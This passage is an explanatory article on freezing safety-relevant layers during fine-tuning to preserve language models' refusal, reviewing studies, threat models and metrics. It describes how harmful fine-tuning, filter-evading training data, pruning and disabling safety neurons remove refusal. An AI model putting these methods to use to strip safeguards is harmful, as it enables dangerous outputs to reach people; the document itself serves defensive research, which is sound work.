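# Layer-Selective Updating as a Defense Against Harmful Fine-Tuning

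## What layer-selective updating is and who controls the training

Layer-selective updating means fine-tuning a language model so that some layers can change freely while others stay fixed or change only within limits. Researchers study it as a defense against harmful fine-tuning, which is further training that deliberately or accidentally removes a model's refusal of dangerous requests. The defense relies on the hypothesis that a limited set of layers produces refusal. If so, protecting those layers should preserve refusal while leaving the rest of the model free to learn the customer's new task.

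Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer converts each token of its input (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and passes these hidden states through a stack of layers. Every layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token by itself. The output of a layer does not replace the hidden state. The layer adds it on. Treating the two parts as one function $f_\ell$ with weights $W_\ell$, and counting layers from 0 at the input:

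$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + f_\ell(h_\ell; W_\ell)$$

All layers add to one running total, called the residual stream, so a late layer can build on an early layer's contribution or cancel it.

Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on new examples, usually far fewer than the original training used. The resulting change in the weights is called the weight update. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two thin matrices, together called an adapter, whose product is the update. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-16 adapter for it has only 131,072. According to *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for comparing defenses, commercial services typically use LoRA or a similar method for customers' jobs, and they do not repeat the expensive safety training afterwards.

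Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, first on written examples and then often with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings steer the training. The result may be shallow. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), describes an earlier finding that refusal depends on a single direction in the residual stream: removing that direction from the hidden states stops the model from refusing, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests.

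### How little data it takes to remove refusal

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. They had access to GPT-3.5 Turbo only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whereas Meta had published the weights of Llama-2-7b-Chat. They then tested each model on 330 other harmful instructions from 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers that scored 5.

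Ten examples raised that rate from 1.8% to 88.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, for less than 20 cents, and from 0.3% to 50.0% on Llama-2. With a hundred examples, the rates were 91.8% and 80.0%. Harmless data also raised the rate, but by less. After one pass over Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, it rose from 5.5% to 31.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% on Llama-2.

Both models are now outdated, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Later models have the same weakness. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, ran a similar attack with LoRA on six later models from four families. Before the attack, the models refused 91 to 100 percent of the prompts from AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests. After training on a hundred harmful examples, they refused at most 6 percent,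 and a judge model rated 84 to 98 percent of the answers unsafe. The number of harmful examples needed varied considerably. Five were enough for Llama-3.1-8B, while for Tulu-3-8B-DPO, a related model with different safety training, ten were not enough but twenty-five were. The largest of the six models has 14 billion parameters, so these results cover mid-sized open models and not the strongest commercial ones.

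How much ordinary data harms newer models is less clear. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, call the loss of safety from previously studied benign datasets comparatively modest on the three Llama and Qwen models they tested, and note that content filters flag some examples in those datasets. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss after LoRA training on school mathematics problems, though smaller than the loss from harmful data. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) also found that harmfulness rose substantially after training on Dolly, another set of everyday instructions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores ended at 0.30 for Llama-3.1-8B and at 0.20 and 0.22 for two larger Qwen models. All three studies include Llama-3.1-8B, so the choice of model cannot fully explain the different results. Training settings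 probably explain part of the difference, since Qi and colleagues had already found that larger learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage from Alpaca worse.

### The update with a mask

In the notation of Qi and colleagues, fine-tuning searches for the update $\Delta\theta$ that solves

$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \sum_i -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\, \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the current weights, $s_i$ for the standing instructions in example $i$, $u_i$ for the user's message and $a_i$ for the answer the trainer wants. The sum is small when the model gives the wanted answers a high probability. No term in it rewards keeping refusal, so ordinary training can weaken refusal when doing so also makes the wanted answers more likely.

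Layer-selective updating adds a restriction. Split the update into one piece per layer, $\Delta W_\ell$, and multiply each piece by a number $m_\ell$ between 0 and 1:

$$W_\ell' = W_\ell + m_\ell\,\Delta W_\ell$$

A layer is frozen when $m_\ell = 0$, free to update when $m_\ell = 1$, and constrained when $m_\ell$ is in between. In a 32-layer model, setting $m_\ell$ to 0 for layers 0 to 17 and to 1 for the rest leaves fourteen layers to learn the task. Safely partial-parameter fine-tuning, the most direct defense of this kind, freezes a block of middle layers. Under LoRA, freezing a layer means putting no adapter on it. A single number per layer can't describe methods that limit the direction of an update instead of its size, so for those a projection matrix replaces $m_\ell$.

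Applying the mask before training produces a different model from applying it afterwards. If a provider sets the mask first, the free layers learn the task while the frozen layers keep their original weights. If the provider trains every layer and then multiplies the weight changes by the mask, the mask removes some layers' changes after all the layers have learned together.

Freezing a layer fixes its weights $W_\ell$ but not its output. Its input $h_\ell$ changes whenever an earlier layer changes, and any later free layer can add something that cancels what the frozen layer contributed. So even a perfectly enforced freeze guarantees only that those weights stay the same. Experiments are needed to show whether it also protects refusal.

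### Four situations

Somebody has to set $m_\ell$, and the value of the defense depends on who that is.

| Situation | Who chooses the data | Who runs the training | Who holds the result | Can the defender enforce a freeze? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental contamination in a fine-tuning service | A customer unaware of the harmful examples | Provider | Provider | Yes |
| Malicious customer of a fine-tuning service | Attacker | Provider | Provider | Yes, though the attacker sets the dose |
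| Open-weight model | Attacker | Attacker | Attacker | No |
| Partially protected release | Attacker | Attacker, on the exposed weights | Attacker, except for the protected part | Only for the protected part, while its protection holds |

In a fine-tuning service, customers upload examples, and the provider trains the model and hosts the result on its own machines. *Surgery* (2026), which proposes a defense for such services, holds the provider fully responsible for safety and assumes that it cannot separate the harmful examples from the good ones. *Antibody* (2026) describes the same division of control and allows for users adding harmful data either intentionally or by accident. A company that overlooks a few harmful exchanges in its support chats uploads much the same kind of file as a customer who added them deliberately.

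When an honest customer's data contains harmful examples by accident, they are probably a small fraction of it. *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a malicious customer can choose both the fraction and the content of the harmful data without knowing the model's architecture. Lee and colleagues therefore offer their tests on mixed data as evidence about accidental contamination only. A defense that works when five percent of the data is harmful may be useful to an honest customer but fail to stop a malicious one who raises the share to fifty percent.

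The malicious customer still has little control over the training. When Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service, they could set only the number of passes over the data. The provider can therefore freeze layers without asking anyone's permission.

Screening uploads helps, but it can miss harmful data, so a provider has good reason to want a second line of defense inside the training run. When Qi and colleagues screened their hundred harmful examples, OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged 17 of the instructions and 21 of the answers, while a GPT-4 judge caught all one hundred. But ten further examples without any toxic wording passed every filter they tried, including the GPT-4 judge, and training on them raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 0 to 87.3%.

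OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, the best-known of this type. It stopped accepting new organizations on May 7, 2026, and remaining customers will lose the ability to start training jobs on January 6, 2027, although models they have already trained will run until OpenAI retires the underlying base models. Hosted fine-tuning continues elsewhere. Microsoft extended training of two GPT-4o models for existing customers, according to *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on its Foundry blog.

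Thinking Machines' Tinker is a borderline case. The company runs LoRA training for open-weight models on its own computers, but the customer writes the training loop, including the loss function, and can download the trained weights. The company could in principle prevent customers from training certain layers on its service, but a customer could still train those layers elsewhere, using either the downloaded weights or the original weights, which are public.

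An attacker with an open-weight model can change the weights, the architecture, the loss function and the way the model runs. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), an early attempt to define what a defense must achieve, calls this the white-box setting. In its black-box setting, the attacker uses a fine-tuning service and can change the model only through an interface that the defender operates.

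Freezing is a black-box defense because it is an instruction to a training program. A published weight file contains only numbers and cannot enforce that instruction, so anyone who has the file can unfreeze every layer by training without the mask. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) make the same objection in *Gradient Immunity* to all defenses that need a particular training framework, because a downstream user may choose another one. Freezing also cannot stop an attacker who trains a tampered adapter at home and publishes it for others to download, because the provider of the original model never sees that training run. This is one of the four routes of attack in the survey by Li and colleagues.

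The developer of an open-weight model can then only change the weights before release so that harmful training becomes slow or expensive. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* distinguishes strong resistance, where no amount of training makes the model harmful, from weak resistance, where harmful training takes more steps than the attacker's budget allows. In practice, current methods aim for weak resistance. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) states that its method slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it, and that two older defenses end at a similar level of harmfulness under the strongest attacks.

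A partially protected release is meant to give the provider back some control. In the version that Huang and colleagues define, the developer publishes most weights for anyone to train and keeps a small safety-critical part intact, for instance by encryption. The mask $m_\ell$ therefore stays at 0 for the protected part, whoever runs the training. The attacker chooses the data, the optimizer and the training program for everything else. The threat model assumes an attacker with one 80-gigabyte graphics processor and around a hundred harmful examples. It excludes attackers who delete, bypass, replace or retrain the protected part, because doing so takes far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. If an attacker can do any of these things, the release is no better protected than an ordinary open-weight model.

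### Refusal rate and unsafe rate

Most results on layer-based defenses are either refusal rates or unsafe rates. The refusal rate is the share of harmful test prompts that the model explicitly declines. The unsafe rate is the share of its answers to those prompts that a second language model, called the judge model, rates as harmful. Subtracting one rate from 100 percent does not give the other.

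In an invented example, a tester asks for an email that tricks bank customers into revealing their passwords, and the model replies, "Emails like this cost people a lot of money every year. If you get one, ring the bank on the number printed on your card." The reply doesn't refuse the request, so it lowers the refusal rate, but it is useless to a fraudster and a sensible judge would rate it safe. A tester who measured only refusals would record the model as harmful. The unsafe rate alone wouldn't show that the model has stopped refusing, which may matter with the next prompt.

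Such answers are common enough to distort a comparison. Lee and colleagues count an answer as a refusal if it is coherent and its first 400 characters contain a listed refusal phrase. They use Llama-Guard-3-8B to judge whether the answer is safe. The two methods disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 answers to harmful prompts, about one in ten. Of these, 8,917 contained no refusal phrase but were rated safe. The other 736 contained a refusal phrase but were rated unsafe, as would happen if an answer apologized and then gave the requested material.

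Unsafe rates from different studies are not directly comparable either. The harmfulness rate of Qi and colleagues counts only answers with the worst of five grades, while Llama-Guard only classifies answers as safe or unsafe. Fine-tuning on a hundred harmful examples raised the rate to 80 percent for Llama-2 on the stricter measure in 2023 and to over 90 percent for Llama-3.1-8B on the looser one in 2026. Those two numbers alone are not enough to tell whether the newer model is more fragile.

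## How to find the layers where fine-tuning and refusal act

Before a provider can freeze anything, it has to decide which layers to protect. Researchers have looked for those layers in several ways, and their answers range from the first four layers to the last few. Much of the disagreement arises because they are answering four different questions:

- Which layers' weights change most during fine-tuning?
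- Which layers' changes matter most for performance on the new task?
- At what depth do the hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts come apart?
- Which parameters does refusal depend on?

The answer to one of these questions is weak evidence about the others. A layer can change a lot during fine-tuning without much effect on the model's outputs, and a model can detect that a request is harmful and still comply.

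### Where the weights change most

The simplest method is to subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, layer by layer, and measure the size of the difference. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, did this as part of a study of Mistral-7B and the OLMo2 family, open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For layer $\ell$ they computed

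$$d_\ell = \sqrt{\sum_{W \in \{W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_O\}} \lVert W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}} \rVert_F^2}$$

The four matrices are the layer's attention weights. The double bars with the subscript $F$ stand for the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in a matrix's entries. The sum over the four matrices leaves out the feed-forward network, so a layer that changed mainly in its feed-forward weights would appear to have changed little.

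On OLMo2-13B the change was about 0.05 in the early layers, began to climb after the midpoint and passed 0.10 in the last layer. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) saw the same rise toward the output in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, for which they fine-tuned twelve base models of roughly 7 billion parameters on ten datasets, producing more than a thousand models. Zhao, Gong and colleagues suggest this may be because the training signal enters at the output and weakens on its way back to the early layers.

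The hidden states drift in a similar pattern. Zhao, Gong and colleagues compared each base model with its fine-tuned version using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two models arrange the same set of prompts in the same pattern. Each model gives a square table of inner products, one for every pair of prompts. With the averages removed, call the base model's table $K_b$ and the fine-tuned model's $K_s$:

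$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(K_b K_s)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(K_b^2)\,\operatorname{tr}(K_s^2)}}$$

A CKA value of 1 means the patterns match, even if one model's states are a rotated or stretched copy of the other's. On OLMo2-32B, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94 by the final layer. The average hidden state also moved sharply away from its original position over the last five layers.

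This drift is weaker evidence about the last layers than the weight changes are. The state near the output includes the altered contributions of all earlier layers, so a late layer would show a changed output even if its own weights had not changed. The drift is also small, since 0.94 is close to 1.

The ranking also depends on how one measures change. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) ranked the individual weights of Llama-3-8B by relative change, which is the size of the change divided by the size of the original weight. By this measure, a tiny weight that doubles outranks a large one that changes by a tenth. About 70% of the total relative change occurred in 1% of the weights. Ye and colleagues could undo many of the largest changes without hurting accuracy, and they called these changes redundant. The redundant changes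 were spread almost evenly across the 32 layers, with, if anything, slightly more near the input (3.77% in layer 0 and 2.84% in layer 31).

### Where the changes matter for the task

To learn what a change does, a researcher has to remove it or limit it to one part of the model, then test the model again. Zhao, Gong and colleagues tried both.

In the first experiment, Zhao, Gong and colleagues replaced blocks of layers in a base model with the same blocks from its fine-tuned version, and vice versa. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, replacing the first fifth of OLMo2-13B's layers lowered accuracy by 0.001, replacing the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003. These differences are too small to support much of a conclusion, although the researchers report that the trend was consistent across datasets and models.

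In the second experiment, which gave larger effects, they divided each model into five equal segments and put LoRA adapters on only some of them, keeping the number of trainable parameters nearly constant. They call training only the middle "mid-block efficient tuning". On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, OLMo2-7B scored 28% with standard LoRA on all layers and 37.5% with adapters on a single segment. The paper describes this segment as upper-middle, but its labels count from the input, so the segment is the second fifth of the stack.

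The larger models gained less. OLMo2-13B did best with the second, third and fourth segments, at 30% compared with 27% for standard LoRA. OLMo2-32B did best with the second and third, at 32% compared with 29%. Training only the layers at one end of the model generally did worse than standard LoRA. The first fifth gave 22% on the 13B model, and the last fifth gave 13.5% on the 1B model, where standard LoRA gave 19%.

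So the last layers change most when every layer can train, yet training only those layers works poorly. These findings are compatible because later layers can build on a change in an early or middle layer, while a change in the last layers can only alter how the model turns a nearly finished computation into words. Zhao, Gong and colleagues argue that this is not enough to improve reasoning. More speculatively, they suggest that new information overwrites old features in the last layers but combines with existing knowledge in the middle ones.

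The width of the good region is uncertain. Zhao, Gong and colleagues recommend training layers anywhere between 20% and 80% of the model's depth and describe this range as a broad plateau. But when they divided OLMo2-13B into ten segments and tested it on ToxiGen, a dataset about toxic language, accuracy peaked at 0.477 in the fifth segment and was back to 0.450 by the seventh, the same as in the first. The eighth segment, also inside the recommended range, scored 0.422. The best choice of segments also differed between models, and they identified it by comparing the results.

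Harada and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without restricting the training. At each relative depth, they correlated how far the weights moved with how much the model's overall accuracy improved. The correlation peaked at about 0.6 of the depth, although the weights moved further in later layers. A correlation can't establish that the middle layers caused the improvement, since good training data might both raise accuracy and happen to move those layers. "Middle" also refers to different layers in these results. In a 32-layer model, 0.6 of the depth is around layer 19, while the second fifth, which worked best for OLMo2-7B, is roughly layers 6 to 12.

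Ye and colleagues found almost the reverse. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to answer factual questions from memory, using five datasets that differed in how well the model already knew the facts. Then they restored four layers at a time to their original weights. Restoring any block between layers 4 and 27 left accuracy between 53% and 60%. Restoring layers 0 to 3 cut accuracy to 22% or less on four of the five datasets, and to under 5% on two of those. On the fifth dataset, accuracy was lowest after restoring the last four layers (28 to 31), at 35%, compared with 54% after restoring layers 0 to 3.

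This conflict probably arises partly because mid-block tuning masks before training, while Ye and colleagues masked afterwards. When they restored layers 0 to 3, layers 4 to 31 received inputs unlike those they had trained on. The collapse shows that the finished model relies on the changes in layers 0 to 3, but not that a model has to change those layers to learn the task.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the layer swaps of Zhao, Gong and colleagues also separated layers that had been trained together, yet barely affected accuracy. Their test may have been too easy to show any damage. A base model can already answer many MMLU questions, so losing part of the fine-tuning lowers the score only slightly. None of these experiments measured refusal.

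### Where harmful and harmless prompts come apart

In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Shen Li and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "safety layers" for a small set of contiguous middle layers that are crucial for telling malicious queries from normal ones. They located these layers in two stages.

In the first stage they gave an aligned model, meaning one with safety training, a set of normal and a set of malicious queries. At every layer they recorded the hidden state at the last position of the query. The model predicts the first token of its answer from this position, and attention can bring information from the whole query into it. They then compared the states in pairs by cosine similarity:

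$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

The value is 1 when two states point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Normal pairs consisted of two normal queries, and mixed pairs of one normal and one malicious query. The normal pairs are the baseline, because any two queries differ somewhat. To take invented numbers, if normal pairs averaged 0.8 at some layer and mixed pairs averaged 0.6, the layer's states would distinguish malicious queries from normal ones by this measure, but they would not if both averaged 0.8. The two averages are close in the early layers and then separate. The layers where the gap opens and widens give a first estimate of the safety layers.

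The second stage locates the boundaries more precisely by changing the weights. Shen Li and colleagues multiplied the weights of a range of layers by a constant and counted how many of 721 harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts the model refused. An example of this type of prompt is a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Harmless prompts suit the test because an aligned model already refuses nearly all openly harmful ones, so those refusals can barely increase. If strengthening a range of layers makes the model refuse more of the harmless prompts, those layers contribute to its caution. Li and colleagues moved the upper and lower boundaries to find the range with the strongest effect.

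The resulting bands were layers 6 to 12 in Llama-3-8B, 6 to 14 in Llama-2-7B, 6 to 11 in Gemma-2B and 11 to 15 in Phi-3-mini. Gemma-2B has 18 layers and the other three have 32, so the bands take up between about a sixth and a third of each model. They also start at different relative depths, about a fifth of the way up the stack in Llama-3-8B and about a third in Gemma-2B and Phi-3-mini. A provider therefore has to repeat the search for each new model.

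The second stage, scaling, is better evidence of what the layers do than the cosine comparison, because it changes the model instead of only observing it. But it measures how often the model refuses harmless prompts. A layer that made the model more likely to refuse prompts containing words like "kill" would score well on the 721 prompts, even if it didn't help the model recognize a harmful request in innocent wording.

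The segment in which OLMo2-7B learned mathematics best, roughly layers 6 to 12, is in almost the same position as the safety layers of Llama-3-8B, which also has 32 layers. The match may be a coincidence, since these are different models. But if the same overlap occurs within a single model, freezing the safety layers would also freeze the layers most useful for learning the customer's task.

### Models without safety training separate the prompts too

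The layers where harmful and harmless prompts separate are not necessarily the layers that keep the model safe. Lee and colleagues tested the link between the two with base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no safety training. If the separation came from safety training, it should be weak or absent in a base model.

They used a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, and fitted the weights so that harmful prompts would tend to score high and harmless prompts low. They took 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts from the same dataset and tested the probe only on prompts they had not used to fit it. They did this at four depths in Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and OLMo-2-13B, and in their three base models, giving each model and its base the same input tokens.

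The results are values of the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). In practice, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. For $n_H$ harmful prompts with scores $s_i$ and $n_B$ harmless prompts with scores $t_j$, and ignoring ties,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_H n_B} \sum_{i=1}^{n_H} \sum_{j=1}^{n_B} \mathbf{1}[s_i > t_j]$$

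The bracket counts 1 when the harmful prompt scores higher and 0 otherwise. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1.

The aligned models reached 0.946 to 0.976, and the base models 0.907 to 0.944. At every depth tested, the aligned model did better than its base model, but only by 0.026 to 0.043, so most of the ability to tell the prompts apart existed before safety training. This is not very surprising, because a model trained on a lot of text about crime and violence has to recognize those subjects to predict the next word.

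Harmful and harmless prompts can be partly separated without a language model. A classifier that looked only at which words the prompts contained scored 0.834 to 0.846, even though Lee and colleagues had chosen prompts from a single dataset to make this difficult. When they took the harmful prompts from AdvBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, word counts alone reached 0.992. A search for safety layers that uses two such different sets of prompts may instead find layers that respond to vocabulary or subject matter.

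Lee and colleagues' six models also largely kept the information that a request was harmful after an attack stopped them from refusing. The attack used a hundred harmful examples. Probes from the original models, applied to the attacked models without refitting, still had an AUROC between 0.750 and 0.995.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't change if an attack lowers every score by the same amount. A fixed cutoff between "harmful" and "harmless" would stop working, however. Something close to this happened. With the original cutoff, the probes classified at most 60 percent of the prompts correctly in 49 of the 72 combinations of model, depth and training run, when guessing would have given 50 percent.

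The control shows that a layer isn't necessarily a safety layer just because a probe can read from it whether a prompt is harmful. It does not refute the bands of safety layers that Shen Li and colleagues identified. A fitted probe can detect a faint difference that hardly affects the cosine similarity of whole hidden states, so safety training may still enlarge the gap they measured. Their scaling test also doesn't depend on how well a layer separates harmful from harmless prompts.

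### Which parameters refusal depends on

A more direct test is to disable part of the model and see whether it still refuses. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, did this with units much smaller than a layer. Their "neuron" is a single row or column of a weight matrix. To judge how much neuron $n$ in layer $\ell$ matters for a query $x$, they set it to zero and measure how far the layer's output moves. The neuron counts as important if

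$$\lVert h_\ell^{\setminus n}(x) - h_\ell(x) \rVert_2 \geq \varepsilon$$

where $h_\ell(x)$ is here the normal output of the layer, $h_\ell^{\setminus n}(x)$ is its output without the neuron, and $\varepsilon$ is a threshold set in advance. A safety neuron is one that passes this test for every query in a collection of harmful queries. Zeroing the neurons one at a time would take far too long, so they used a method that estimates many effects in parallel.

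The definition does not involve refusal, and a neuron that matters for every kind of text could also meet it. The evidence that these are safety neurons therefore comes from an experiment. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues disabled these neurons, about half a percent of the total, in three aligned models and, as a control, disabled the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Model | Harmful answers before | Random neurons disabled | Safety neurons disabled |
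|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4.2% | 6.0% | 87.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 19.0% | 21.9% | 82.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 36.7% | 38.6% | 86.5% |

Average accuracy on MMLU and GSM8K fell by at most three points, so the models had not simply broken down. The harmfulness figures come from keyword matching rather than a judge model, so they may include some answers that neither refused nor helped.

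Zhao, Zhang and colleagues disabled the safety neurons in more and more layers, starting at the input. Safety collapsed almost completely once they had disabled those in the first 10 layers of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, or the first 16 layers of Llama-3-8B. When they started at the output, safety collapsed only after they had disabled nearly all the safety neurons. They conclude that the first several layers handle safety together. In Llama-2-7B, 77% of the safety neurons were in attention, although attention has fewer than half as many parameters as the feed-forward networks.

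The "first several layers" partly overlap with the middle bands that Shen Li and colleagues identified. The first 16 layers of Llama-3-8B include the whole band from 6 to 12. The first 10 layers of Llama-2-7B, layers 0 to 9, include only the start of the band from 6 to 14. A cumulative test also can't show which of the first 10 layers mattered. The two results disagree more clearly about the upper part of the Llama-2 band. Disabling the safety neurons from layer 10 upward did not break refusal by itself, so those in layers 10 to 14 do not seem to be essential.

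Safety neurons also differ by language. Across English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese, the safety neurons for one language typically overlapped with those for another by less than 30%. A provider that protected only the English neurons might therefore leave most of the Thai ones exposed. The same may not be true of whole layers, because different neurons can lie in the same layer.

*Refusal is redundantly distributed, not localized*, a LessWrong forum post, describes an experiment on hidden states instead of weights. It builds on the finding that refusal depends on a single direction, usually measured at layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The post reports that removing a separately measured direction at each layer had the same effect whether or not layer 12 was included. This is one informal experiment on one model, but it fits the way a residual stream works, since many layers can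 add to the same direction and none has to be indispensable.

The word "localized" can therefore mean different things. Disabling safety neurons shows that the existing model needs them to refuse. Lee and colleagues use activation patching, copying hidden states from the original model into the attacked one, to show the depth at which refusal can be restored. But an attacker can retrain the model, and none of the methods in the table below tests whether refusal would survive training of the unfrozen layers.

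| Method | Question answered | Layers named |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the weight change (Zhao, Gong and colleagues; Harada and colleagues) | Where do the weights change most? | The last layers |
| CKA between base and fine-tuned models (Zhao, Gong and colleagues) | Where do the hidden states change most? | From layer 56 to the end in OLMo2-32B |
| LoRA on chosen segments (Zhao, Gong and colleagues) | Which layers learn the task best when the others stay fixed? | Second fifth in OLMo2-7B; second to fourth fifths in OLMo2-13B; second and third fifths in OLMo2-32B |
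| Correlation of weight change with accuracy gain (Harada and colleagues) | At what depth do larger changes go with larger gains? | Around 0.6 of the depth |
| Restoring four layers at a time (Ye and colleagues) | Which changes does the fine-tuned model rely on? | Layers 0 to 3 in Llama-3-8B; layers 28 to 31 on one of five datasets |
| Cosine similarity, then scaling (Shen Li and colleagues) | Where do normal and malicious queries come apart, and which layers make the model more cautious? | 6 to 12 in Llama-3-8B; 6 to 14 in Llama-2-7B; 6 to 11 in Gemma-2B; 11 to 15 in Phi-3-mini |
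| Linear probe on base and aligned models (Lee and colleagues) | Does separating the prompts require safety training? | None in particular: base models separate them at all four depths tested |
| Disabling safety neurons (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues) | Which parameters does refusal depend on? | First 10 layers in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B; first 16 in Llama-3-8B |

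## How to freeze layers during fine-tuning, and what it costs

Freezing experiments directly test whether refusal survives while the rest of the model trains. An early experiment froze individual weights scattered throughout the network, and it mostly failed. Later work froze a block of whole layers and did much better in its first tests, apparently with little downside for the customer.

### Freezing single weights

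Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, scored the individual weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat by their importance for refusal. They took harmful requests together with the model's own refusals and computed, for each weight,

$$I(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}_x \left| W_{ij}\, \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial W_{ij}} \right|$$

Here $L(x)$ is the loss on example $x$, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over the examples. The loss is low when the model gives the refusal a high probability. Multiplying a weight by its gradient estimates how much the loss would change if that weight were set to zero.

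They then searched for weights that scored high on refusals but not on ordinary instructions. After they removed fewer than 3% of the weights this way, the model complied with nearly all harmful prompts. Its average accuracy on six ordinary benchmarks stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before.

If refusal depends on so few weights, freezing them should preserve it while leaving most of the model trainable. Wei and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the model on 10, 50 or 100 harmless Alpaca examples. They froze weights in descending order of safety score. The table shows the share of 100 harmful prompts that the model failed to refuse after fine-tuning, counting any response without a refusal phrase as a failure.

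| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing made a real difference only when the model was fine-tuned on ten examples, and even in that case Wei and colleagues count it as effective only when more than half of the weights were frozen. The model still failed to refuse 23% of the prompts, though it had refused all of them before fine-tuning. The table also lacks a control that freezes the same number of low-scoring weights. This might have helped too, because freezing two thirds of the weights leaves the model much less room to change.

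Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the frozen weights. They did not trace such a pathway, but one could form within a single weight matrix. Each output of the matrix is a sum, $\sum_j W_{ij} x_j$, so if only some of the weights are frozen, training can change the others until their terms outweigh the frozen ones. Freezing a whole layer prevents this within the layer, so any compensation has to come from other layers. This suggests, but does not prove, that freezing whole layers works better than freezing scattered weights.

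### The procedure

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* proposed safely partial-parameter fine-tuning (SPPFT), which freezes the safety layers and trains everything else. A provider would carry it out in four steps:

1. Choose the band of layers, by comparing hidden states and then scaling weights. For Llama-3-8B the published band is layers 6 to 12.
2. Block the gradients of those layers, so that the optimizer cannot change them.
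3. Train the remaining parameters on the customer's data in the usual way.
4. Compare the frozen weights with a copy saved before the run and confirm that they are identical.

For plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the second step amounts to

$$W_\ell \leftarrow W_\ell - \eta\, m_\ell\, \nabla_{W_\ell} L, \qquad m_\ell = \begin{cases} 0 & 6 \le \ell \le 12 \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

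Shen Li and colleagues did this under full fine-tuning. The last step, comparing the frozen layers with the saved copy, is useful because setting gradients to zero doesn't always keep weights still. AdamW, a widely used optimizer, also shrinks every weight assigned to it by a tiny fraction at each step, whatever the gradient. It is safer to leave the frozen layers out of the optimizer. The comparison will also catch numbering mistakes, where one program counts layers from 1 and another from 0.

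Under LoRA, training never changes the original weights, so freezing a layer means giving it no adapter. To verify the freeze, one can check that the adapter file contains no matrices for layers 6 to 12 and that those layers still match the original model after the adapter is merged.

Choosing which band of layers to freeze is the least certain step. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) repeated the search on the same four models and could not identify the safety layers in any of them. By contrast, *Surgery* reviews several methods for ranking layers and finds their results largely consistent, with early and middle layers mattering most. Its own probe was most accurate around layer 10, but a probe's accuracy at a layer is weak evidence that refusal depends on that layer.

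Zongmin Li and colleagues tested the procedure for finding which layers to freeze, not the effect of freezing them, so the failed replication doesn't show that freezing layers 6 to 12 is useless. It does create a problem for a provider with a new model, because there is no published band of layers to copy and the search procedure may not give a clear answer.

### How much of the model stays trainable

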